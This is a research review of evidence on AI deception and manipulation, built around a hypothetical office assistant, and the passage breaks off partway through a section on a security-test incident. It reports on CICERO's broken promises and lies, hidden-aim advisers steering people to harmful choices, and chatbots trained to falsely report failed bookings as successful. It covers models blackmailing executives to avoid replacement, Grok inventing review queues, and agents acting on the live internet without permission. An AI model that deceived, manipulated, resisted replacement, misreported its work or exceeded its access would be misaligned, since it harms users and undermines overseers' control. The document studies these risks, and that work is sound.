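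Even if CICERO was always sincere, its allies had little protection. A system can describe its current plan accurately in every message and still be unreliable if its planner gives no weight to earlier promises. An office assistant with the same design could sincerely offer the manager a refund on Monday and drop it on Tuesday because another task earned more points.

Tying messages to moves also did not keep CICERO honest about other matters. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The lie may have helped it pass as human, but a language model could also produce such an excuse because people write similar ones.

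In a negotiation game with human participants, an earlier Meta system pretended to be interested in items it didn't value so that it could later give them up as a concession. Meta's researchers acknowledged that it had learned to do this without being designed to. The deception didn't require breaking a promise, because the other side could still receive everything agreed in the final deal.

### New games with CICERO

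Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 more games to measure how honest and persuasive CICERO was. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO filled the other places. Before negotiating, people entered the moves they planned to make. They also marked their own lies and any messages they received that they thought were lies.

Software then compared the commitments in the messages with the final orders. It counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

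| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| People to other people | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| People to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% | 7.0% |

CICERO broke its word less often than people did, and was about half as successful as they were at persuading people. But about half of the broken commitments the software flagged weren't real, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. The software could only check promises about particular moves, so it would miss a false offer of a general alliance. It also counted honest changes of plan as broken commitments. CICERO's lower rate therefore doesn't rule out the kind of scheme *AI Deception* describes.

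People marked 14.4 per cent of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. They knew that an AI was playing and usually worked out which players it controlled. They also lied in about 5 per cent of their messages to CICERO, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to each other.

People told each other 45 lies. The recipients marked 162 human messages as lies, but only five of those actually were. If managers are no better at spotting lies, being more suspicious of an assistant would mostly lead them to reject its honest offers.

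CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but probably not because of what it said. In a separate set of 180 games between copies of CICERO, the best form of communication gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. CICERO's victories are therefore weak evidence that false promises help a player win.

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model made promises to participants and could then keep or break them, though it may have missed some. CICERO's games of Diplomacy are the closest available test of how people respond to an AI's promises, although Diplomacy players expect betrayal.

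### Advisers with a hidden aim

There is more evidence on AI advisers that secretly favour one option. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents running on GPT-4o. Each participant considered three invented situations. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

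Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably didn't exist, one over budget, or one with a low price but costly subscription fees. Participants rated all four options out of 10, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, then rated the options again.

The experimenters told the neutral agent to help the user. They gave the second agent a hidden aim, with 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the good one. The third agent had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

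| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases. These are from its results and detailed tables.)

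Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two percentages, was between 0.64 and 0.68 for the harmful switches. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

However, the harmful switches include people who moved from one harmful option to another, which partly explains why the neutral agent's rate was so high. The ratings are easier to interpret. After the conversations about purchases, the neutral agent's group rated the secretly promoted product 5.7 on average, while the other two groups rated it 7.0 and 7.6. The neutral group rated the good product 7.2, and the others rated it 5.8 and 5.2. Before the conversations, the groups had rated both products about the same.

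The agent with the list of tactics rarely invented facts. In conversations about purchases, 23.1 per cent of its replies diverted attention from drawbacks and 15.8 per cent presented drawbacks as benefits, while 3.9 per cent contained fabricated information. The first two tactics are closer to the office assistant's three good reports than to an outright lie. But participants had already read descriptions of all the options, so the agent had to draw attention away from facts they had seen, whereas the office assistant can keep two reports from the manager altogether.

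Few participants mentioned signs of a hidden aim when the experimenters asked for general impressions after the purchases. The share was 13.2 per cent among those whose agent had only a hidden aim and 28.9 per cent among those whose agent also had the tactics. Most people in both groups called their agent helpful. The tactics may have made the hidden aim easier to notice, and they didn't significantly increase harmful switches.

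Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to influence people, even without special tactics. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because their prompt also told the agent to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities. No group talked to an agent that openly promoted one product, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from hiding the aim and how much from ordinary one-sided persuasion.

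### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested one-sided influence on a much larger scale, using Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in Britain) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects.

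The experimenters then assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering.** Gemini had a covert goal, such as increasing support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- **Non-explicit steering.** Gemini had a covert goal but no instructions to use these techniques. The prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
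- **Static cards.** Participants read a set of cards that favoured one side and did not talk to the model.

After a conversation of at least five exchanges, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also use bonus money to make a donation, back their investment plan or get a trial of the supplement. The donations, investments and trials were not real, but participants believed they were giving up part of their pay.

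The experimenters counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started out neutral or on the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after a conversation with the odds after reading the cards. In finance, for example, 316 people in the explicit condition strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. After reading the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 4.76. The shares who strengthened their belief were 49 and 17 per cent, so people were about 2.9 times as likely to do so after the conversation, not 4.76 times.

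In each cell of the table, the first figure is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. Brackets mark results whose 95 per cent confidence interval includes 1, meaning no clear difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46; 1.39 | 4.76; 3.53 | (1.04); 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10; 1.83 | 3.44; 3.05 | 1.42; (0.79) |
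| Petition or adviser | 1.34; 1.25 | (1.20); (1.16) | (1.07); (1.05) |
| Use of bonus money | (1.25); (1.25) | 1.52; 1.38 | (1.16); (1.02) |

The model changed beliefs more reliably than actions. Conversations clearly affected what people did with their bonus only in finance. About 62 per cent in the explicit condition and 60 per cent in the non-explicit condition invested some of it, compared with 52 per cent after the cards. But they invested it in whatever plan they had just chosen, even if the model had argued against it. They may therefore have invested more often because talking about funds made them more confident, not because they were following the model's advice.

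### What the one-sided cards leave out

Every group received cards with one-sided information. In the policy studies, all six cards supported the same side. In finance, three contained arguments for one fund and three contained arguments against the other. In health, three were favourable reviews of one supplement and three were unfavourable reviews of its rival. The odds ratios therefore show what a conversation added to one-sided information. Measuring the effect of selecting the information would require a group with balanced cards.

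The cards seem to have been quite persuasive in health. Of the people who initially preferred the other supplement, 46 per cent switched after reading the cards, compared with 41 per cent after a conversation with non-explicit steering and 55 per cent after one with explicit steering. Some would have switched anyway, and without a balanced group we can't tell how many. But a few favourable reviews worked about as well as a model that argued for the same supplement, so an assistant may be able to steer people by forwarding three favourable reports without discussing them.

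The success of the cards also makes the model look weaker in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants may have found reviews from a supposed focus group especially appealing. They also think the model's safety training on health may have made its conversations less engaging. Participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

People often failed to notice that the model was one-sided. After the non-explicit policy conversations, they gave it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for providing a balanced and objective perspective. Jin, Luca and Martin similarly found that people were not sceptical enough when a human sender gave them selective information. In the health conversations, the model scored only about 2.5, which may be another reason it had less influence there.

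Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those for participants in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, participants in India were more likely to take action or use their bonus, but fewer strengthened their beliefs. A company that tested its assistant only on British staff could therefore misjudge its effect on staff in India.

### More manipulation without more influence

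In the policy studies, a second language model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent with non-explicit steering, where the experimenters gave Gemini only a covert goal and told it not to deceive. The 8.8 per cent figure is more relevant to the office assistant, which has a renewal score and no instruction to manipulate.

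The higher rate did not clearly increase influence, as none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. Ordinary arguments may account for most of the influence in both. Some techniques may also have put people off, since appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the model's favour. But people changed their beliefs more when the model attacked other groups or raised doubts about other sources of information.

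These associations don't show what effect each technique has. The model may have used fear and guilt only when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain the choice of technique. An experiment would have to assign techniques at random to rule this out.

Instructions to manipulate sometimes increased the AI's influence. With explicit instructions, more people strengthened their beliefs about finance and health, and more reversed their beliefs about health. The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, so we don't know which techniques caused these changes. How often the AI used such techniques didn't consistently predict how much it influenced people, so a company that reduced the number of manipulative messages from its assistant would still have to test whether the assistant had become less influential.

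One of the eight techniques was false promises, which the researchers defined as tempting someone with a reward that the speaker cannot ensure and that is very unlikely to arrive. The refund offer fits this definition. But no group received only false promises, and Gemini could mix several techniques in one conversation, so the study can't show how many people would accept such an offer.

### Persuading people with facts

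Other experiments suggest why a model might not need special tactics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the experimenters compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

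Conversations persuaded people more than a 200-word message did, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5. This supports the DeepMind finding that conversation can add to the effect of one-sided text, although people also read much more in a conversation.

The experimenters randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective than facts. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

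The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate. A model that has to produce many supporting claims may run out of accurate ones. The finding doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people, since people may respond to the number of claims without checking any.

Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 points, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. It added less to the leading commercial models, about 0.6 points on average.

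An operator could use the same method to increase contract renewals. The system would then favour tactics that had led to renewals before, whether or not they were honest, as with the bargaining agents trained on profit.

The number of claims doesn't measure how one-sided they are. The models had to argue for an assigned position, which favored choosing facts that supported it. But no group heard both sides from an equally informative model, so the results, like those of the DeepMind studies, don't show how much leaving out the other side contributed to the effect.

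### Competing with expert persuaders

AI can now outperform people who persuade others for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, who could help choose the topics, prepare in advance and compete for prizes of up to £1,000.

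Debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The experimenters then let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. This did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive, and the AI still moved views by 4.1 points more than they did.

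The AI lost its lead when the experimenters limited it to roughly the length and speed of human replies. Debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The limited AI still did about as well as the coached debaters, who had moved people by 9.7 points. Restricting an assistant to short messages might therefore reduce its influence but leave it persuasive.

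In the final experiment, participants could donate real money to Save the Children, which makes it better evidence about behaviour than a hypothetical purchase. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. This doesn't show that deception works, because an honest appeal can also raise money. If anything, an assistant that can win a renewal by presenting a lot of relevant information has less need to invent a refund.

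### From paid participants to a manager

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, they didn't have to buy the products they chose, and those in the policy part of the DeepMind studies could give up at most a bonus of about £3. People may accept advice that they would check if more were at stake. A manager who could lose $3,000 on a supplier, for example, has more reason to ask for the other delivery reports.

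Many participants also had less opportunity than she would to check what the AI told them. The DeepMind studies used invented funds, supplements and charities, and stopped people from leaving the browser window to look anything up. But she may be busier than someone whose only task is to talk to a chatbot.

Paying people to take part could distort the results in either direction. Some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, while others may have been more suspicious because they knew they were in a study. The comparison groups were also paid, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if a long conversation makes the purpose of the study more obvious than a few cards do.

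Most conversations lasted minutes. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. This fading would protect the manager only if she could still reverse her decision, and a contract she has signed stays in force after she changes her mind. A single conversation also ends before a person could notice that a promised refund hasn't arrived, so these experiments can't show how quickly people stop believing an assistant that breaks its promises.

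The experimenters gave every persuading model a side to argue for, so the experiments measure what models can do to people on request. They provide much less evidence of how often a model would do it unprompted. Gemini's non-explicit condition most resembles the office scenario, but even then the experimenters wrote the covert goal into the prompt.

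## What the AI gains from knowing or watching its target

The models in most of these experiments started out knowing little about the people they talked to, unlike an assistant that reads the manager's mail. An AI can learn about someone in three ways. Its operator can supply facts, such as the person's age or their department's budget. The AI can infer traits from what the person writes to it, such as that they find decisions stressful. It can also continuously observe their mail, work and dealings with colleagues. Most randomised experiments with human participants test the effect of supplied facts, probably because researchers can easily give a model a short profile of one participant and withhold it for the next.

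### Debates with and without a profile

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes 600 short online debates involving 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

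GPT-4 with the profile did best. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than against a human without a profile. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this figure as the gain from personalisation, but it also includes the gain from replacing a person with GPT-4. Without a profile, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than the human's, though that difference could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the profile raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 per cent.

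The original article called this last difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 3 per cent decrease to a 128 per cent increase. The profile may have made GPT-4 much more persuasive, or it may have made no difference. It didn't clearly help the human debaters either.

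### Why other experiments found smaller effects

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write single messages on four political issues, some of them tailored using up to nine facts about the reader. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points on average and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Using more facts did not clearly help. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point, while a typical conversation moved people by 8 points or more.

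"Personalised" meant different things in these studies. Salvi's debaters saw six demographic facts. In one version of the larger political experiments, the model saw how participants first rated the issue and their written explanation, which should be more useful than their age. But participants in those experiments could talk to the model for up to ten turns, so even a model without the data could find out what they thought. Salvi's debates had only three stages, and participants were arguing a side they might not believe in, so GPT-4 could learn much less from what they wrote. That may have made the profile more valuable. The simplest explanation, though, is that Salvi's estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a small effect.

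Hackenburg and Margetts suggest other reasons for their result. The best argument on an issue may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also misjudge what members of a group believe, or reduce them to a stereotype that puts them off. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they tested one model with one kind of prompt and expect other experiments to find an advantage.

Tailoring a message to a wrong guess about the reader can make it less persuasive. When Hackenburg and Margetts tailored messages to false information about the reader, opinions moved by 3.1 points, half as much as with generic messages. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had people read donation appeals and then divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and charities. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person were less effective in one experiment, and appeals written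 for the right kind were more effective in the other. An assistant that guesses at the manager's worries could therefore do worse than one that sends everybody the same message, and reading her mail would help it avoid guessing wrong.

The AI may not need to personalise anything, however. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment with 407 people in which an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. The results suggest that people are more likely to follow the assistant than the expert, even when the assistant knows nothing about them.

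### Choosing facts for one particular person

Knowing the manager's age and political affiliation would barely help the office assistant work out which delivery reports the manager has read. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested information closer to what the assistant has. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. The researchers designed the games so that a target who learns two particular facts will prefer the persuader's proposal, while one who learns everything will prefer a different one. The persuader therefore has to disclose some facts and withhold others.

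The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in some games, but had to ask or guess in others. The table shows how often OpenAI's model o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

| Target | o3, without the information | o3, with it | Human, without it | Human, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that chooses rationally | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
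| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the software, o3 did very poorly without the information. Against people it did well either way, and the difference between 51 and 66 per cent could be due to chance. The jump from 43 to 94 per cent is the strongest sign in any of these studies that knowing the target helps an AI choose what to disclose, but it comes from only 23 games without the information and 18 with it. The researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the values they had given in a survey. With looser exclusion criteria, the difference was no longer significant.

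When o3 wasn't told what its targets knew or valued, it rarely tried to find out. It asked human targets less than once per game and disclosed four or five facts, about twice as many as human persuaders did. People often volunteer what they want, which the software never did, so o3 could succeed without asking. An assistant that reads the manager's mail can also learn what the manager wants without asking.

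The targets did badly as a result. In the role-playing experiment, they earned $1 for each game in which they chose the best option for themselves, and their average bonus was 9 cents.

### Learning whom to treat differently

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what the persuader would know about its target. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn from feedback which people to treat differently. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in rounds. In each round it talked with another model playing the user, which gave a thumbs up or down, and training made the approved replies more likely.

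In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most approved when it gave sound advice, but some approved when it encouraged them. Text in the chatbot's input hinted that the users who wanted encouragement were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others sound advice.

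Because the model was rewarded for users' approval, it had to tell two groups of users apart to please both. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of 98 per cent of users, and giving everyone sound advice would have lost the approval of the other 2 per cent. Training favours whatever cues predict approval, so a model can learn to look for gullible people without being told to. The cues in this experiment came from background text that the researchers had generated, so it falls somewhere between giving the model facts about its users and leaving it to infer their traits.

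In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. It didn't need to know anything about the users, because none of them could check whether the booking had failed. A renewal score could also teach the office assistant to say it had filed refund claims when it hadn't.

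Later work found that this kind of targeting depends on what information the model has. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were at fault in a dispute. Other Reddit users had judged half of these people to be at fault.

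When the model wasn't told during training what users wanted, it became more lenient with everyone. For every 10-point increase in the share of users seeking validation, it cleared at-fault posters 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Asking for honesty hardly helped. Across the main training runs, the clearance rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request. When users stated what they wanted during training, the model learned to tailor its verdicts to them. It cleared posters who wanted validation at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest than it had been before training.

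An office assistant trained on renewals could learn to make false offers only to managers who are likely to accept if it can read budgets, but might otherwise become a little less honest with everyone. Targeted deception would be harder to notice, because most managers would see only honest behaviour. Both studies used small models and simulated users, so they show what training can teach a model but not how often commercial assistants behave this way.

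### Sensors in a headset

Continuous observation is harder to test on people. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 participants wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Participants learned this only midway through the study.

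While the sensing was secret, it raised the chatbot's average rating for persuasiveness from 2.3 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. Over the whole study, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. But when sensing was on, the researchers also prompted the chatbot to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone. It then asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions, which may have been persuasive regardless of the sensor data. Giving another group the same prompt with random heart-rate data would help to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the sensing.

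After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in the persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.4 points to 0.3, but there was no clear sign that its effect on their opinions shrank too. Because the announcement always came halfway through, tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that political advertisements tailored to people's personalities still had an advantage when shown with pop-up warnings.

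### Blackmail from a company mailbox

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that gave models access like the office assistant's. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies, gave each a harmless business goal, and let them read sensitive information and send mail without approval. The company then either planned to replace the model or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal.

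*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's description of the best-known case. Claude controlled an email account with access to all of a company's mail, found that an executive was having an affair, and sent him a message threatening to tell his wife and his superiors. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes an earlier version of the case from the document Anthropic released with Claude 4. In that version, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

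VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65 to 96 per cent for leading models. Developers have since replaced them, so the rates are a poor guide to what current models would do.

One objection is that the scenario was contrived. The mailbox happened to contain a damaging secret about the person who threatened the model's goal, and the model had few other ways to protect that goal. Anthropic acknowledged much of this. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had deliberately limited the models' choices, and that its researchers said leading models would normally refuse harmful requests. The researchers also argued that the consistency across providers pointed to a fundamental risk rather than a quirk of one company's models. That consistency is a good reason not to blame a single company's training, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about the scenario, because models from every provider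 faced similarly limited choices.

The rates therefore suggest how readily these models used personal information against someone when they had little else to try. The office assistant has better options, such as sending all five reports or finding a cheaper supplier. And because the executive was fictional, the experiment can't show whether a real person would have given in.

### Threats and false offers

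Blackmail also works differently from a pretended agreement. The target has to believe either one, but she gives in to a threat to avoid harm and accepts a false offer to get what it promises. If the secret is damaging enough, a threat can work even when she doubts it will be carried out. Suppose the assistant threatens to reveal a secret unless the manager renews, which would cost her $3,000 more than the next best supplier. If exposure would do her $30,000 in damage and she trusts the assistant to stay silent once she complies, she should give in if she thinks the chance of exposure is above one in ten. By the acceptance rule, a manager with money to spare needed at least a one-in-three chance of getting the refund.

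The threat and the false offer also differ in what happens afterwards. Once she gives in to the threat, the assistant only has to stay silent, so she never learns whether it was bluffing. She can discover that a refund offer was false by checking whether the money has arrived, though she may be happy with the offer until next month. However, she knows immediately from a threat that the assistant is working against her, and she can report it that day.

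Observation matters more for blackmail than for a false offer, because the assistant has nothing to threaten her with until it learns the secret. It could promise her a refund without reading her messages, though reading them would help it tailor the offer. Anthropic's results therefore show that observation can give a model a means of pressure, but they don't show how much it would add to a false offer.

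The methods can overlap. A blackmailer implicitly promises to keep a secret if the victim complies. If the blackmailer plans to reveal the secret anyway, that promise is a pretended agreement, though the threat itself is closer to coercion.

### The same false offer, with and without observation

The strongest evidence that observation increases an AI's influence comes from cases where the AI learns what a person knows and wants, but it depends on only 41 games with o3. Demographic facts seem to add little. None of these experiments tested the same false offer with and without observation, so there is no good basis for estimating how much observation would help with a pretended agreement.

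Such an experiment could have participants act as managers for a week, with mailboxes, budgets and a bonus that depends on their decisions. The assistant would read the mail of half the participants and then choose which of them to approach with a refund offer. Among the other half, it would choose at random. Because the wording and the sum would be the same in every offer, any difference in acceptance would come from whom the assistant approached and when. In a second version, the assistant could also adapt the wording and the sum.

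The managers' circumstances would have to vary in ways that matter for the offer. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) has suitable material, including matched messages in which a customer says money is either extremely tight or not an issue. The researchers could pay every promised refund at the end, since a later payment can't change who accepted. If observation raised acceptance from 50 to 60 per cent, they would need to make the offer to about 390 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

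## Case reports from deployed and internet-connected agents

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence on pretended agreements in ordinary use comes from people who say an AI made one with them while they were using a product or running a software project. But they could usually see only what the AI wrote to them, so they had little evidence of why it wrote it.

### Grok's review queue

The closest match to the refund offer involves Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok edits. Over several months, Grok described to a user who wanted changes to Grokipedia internal review queues, ticket numbers, waiting times of 48 to 72 hours, channels to human staff and a process for publishing the edits. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) found the case in a post on X and report in *Scheming in the wild* that these systems either didn't exist or were out of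 Grok's reach. When the user confronted Grok, it admitted to a sustained misrepresentation.

The false claims about a queue and ticket numbers made the promised waiting times easier to believe. A ticket number for the refund would likewise give the office manager reason to think somebody was already working on it.

The story was also plausible because Grokipedia does accept suggestions from the public. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), people can propose changes, but Grok does all the editing and now submits most of the suggestions too. So there was probably no team of human editors waiting for this user's suggestions.

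Grok presented its promises as sincere and had no way of keeping them, so they fit the definition of a pretended agreement. It is much less clear that they were part of a strategy. Help desk replies often include ticket numbers and waiting times, and a language model may simply reproduce that pattern. Approval from users could also have taught Grok to write such messages, much as it taught the booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

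Grok's confession is not conclusive, because a model that has just read an accusation may simply agree with it. Models also invent motives, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in one of the announcement games.

The user seems to have kept sending suggestions for months, so the promises may well have affected what they did. But some people would have persisted without any promises, and one user's story can't show whether they would have been among them. Nothing in the case suggests that Grok had studied the user or withheld true information to steer them.

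### Nearly 700 incidents on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The posts had to mention AI together with words for scheming or for reactions such as shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. They found about 3.4 million. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored those from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour.

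After the researchers merged duplicates, the 895 posts that scored at least 5 came to 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, which means that scheming is a better explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about the source. Some of the 698 incidents involved open disobedience rather than deception, such as an agent that kept deleting a user's emails after being told to stop.

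The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI doesn't fully explain the increase. But neither comparison accounts for how many people had started using agents. Several popular agents and models came out during those months, and a person whose agent has access to files and email has more opportunities to see it misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or changes in what people report could explain the rise. To calculate a rate, they would need to know how many conversations had no incident.

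Their evidence also depends on who chose to post and what they included. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, so the study probably over-represents coding agents. A screenshot can be fake, or omit an earlier instruction that explains the AI's behaviour. The researchers prompted Claude to give doubtful posts lower scores, but Claude could judge only the material it was given. The researchers suggest contacting the people who posted as a further check for some uses of the data.

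The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's agreement with the consensus of two human experts was 0.77, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. This is good evidence that Claude reads such posts much as an expert would, though it is no evidence that the posts are true. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose Claude from nine models, so the 0.77 may be slightly too high.

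Several of the smaller incidents resemble parts of the office case:

| What the user reported | Resemblance to the office case | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| An agent invented alerts about popular posts, promised to stop when the user caught it, and carried on | A promise it didn't keep | Whether it ever planned to stop |
| A coding agent invented results to make a bug look fixed, "so you'd stop being angry" | A false claim suited to the user's mood | Whether it gave its real reason |
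| Gemini used stored information about the user's past work, then claimed to have guessed it | Observation that the AI concealed | Whether its recorded reasoning, which contained a plan to hide the source, explains the reply |
| Gemini planned to accept another AI's good points so that it would "look objective" | A false appearance of neutrality | How much this was due to its belief that the user was testing it |

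The user in the third case found out about the stored information only because it appeared in Gemini's output. If an office assistant silently used a manager's mail to decide when to approach her, she would have no such clue.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has stricter criteria. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception. Totals such as 44 and 698 depend heavily on what researchers count and where they look.

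### False identities in a security test

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a much better documented case in its own evaluations, where it had the agents' full records and not just screenshots. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had asked agents to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. Across 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

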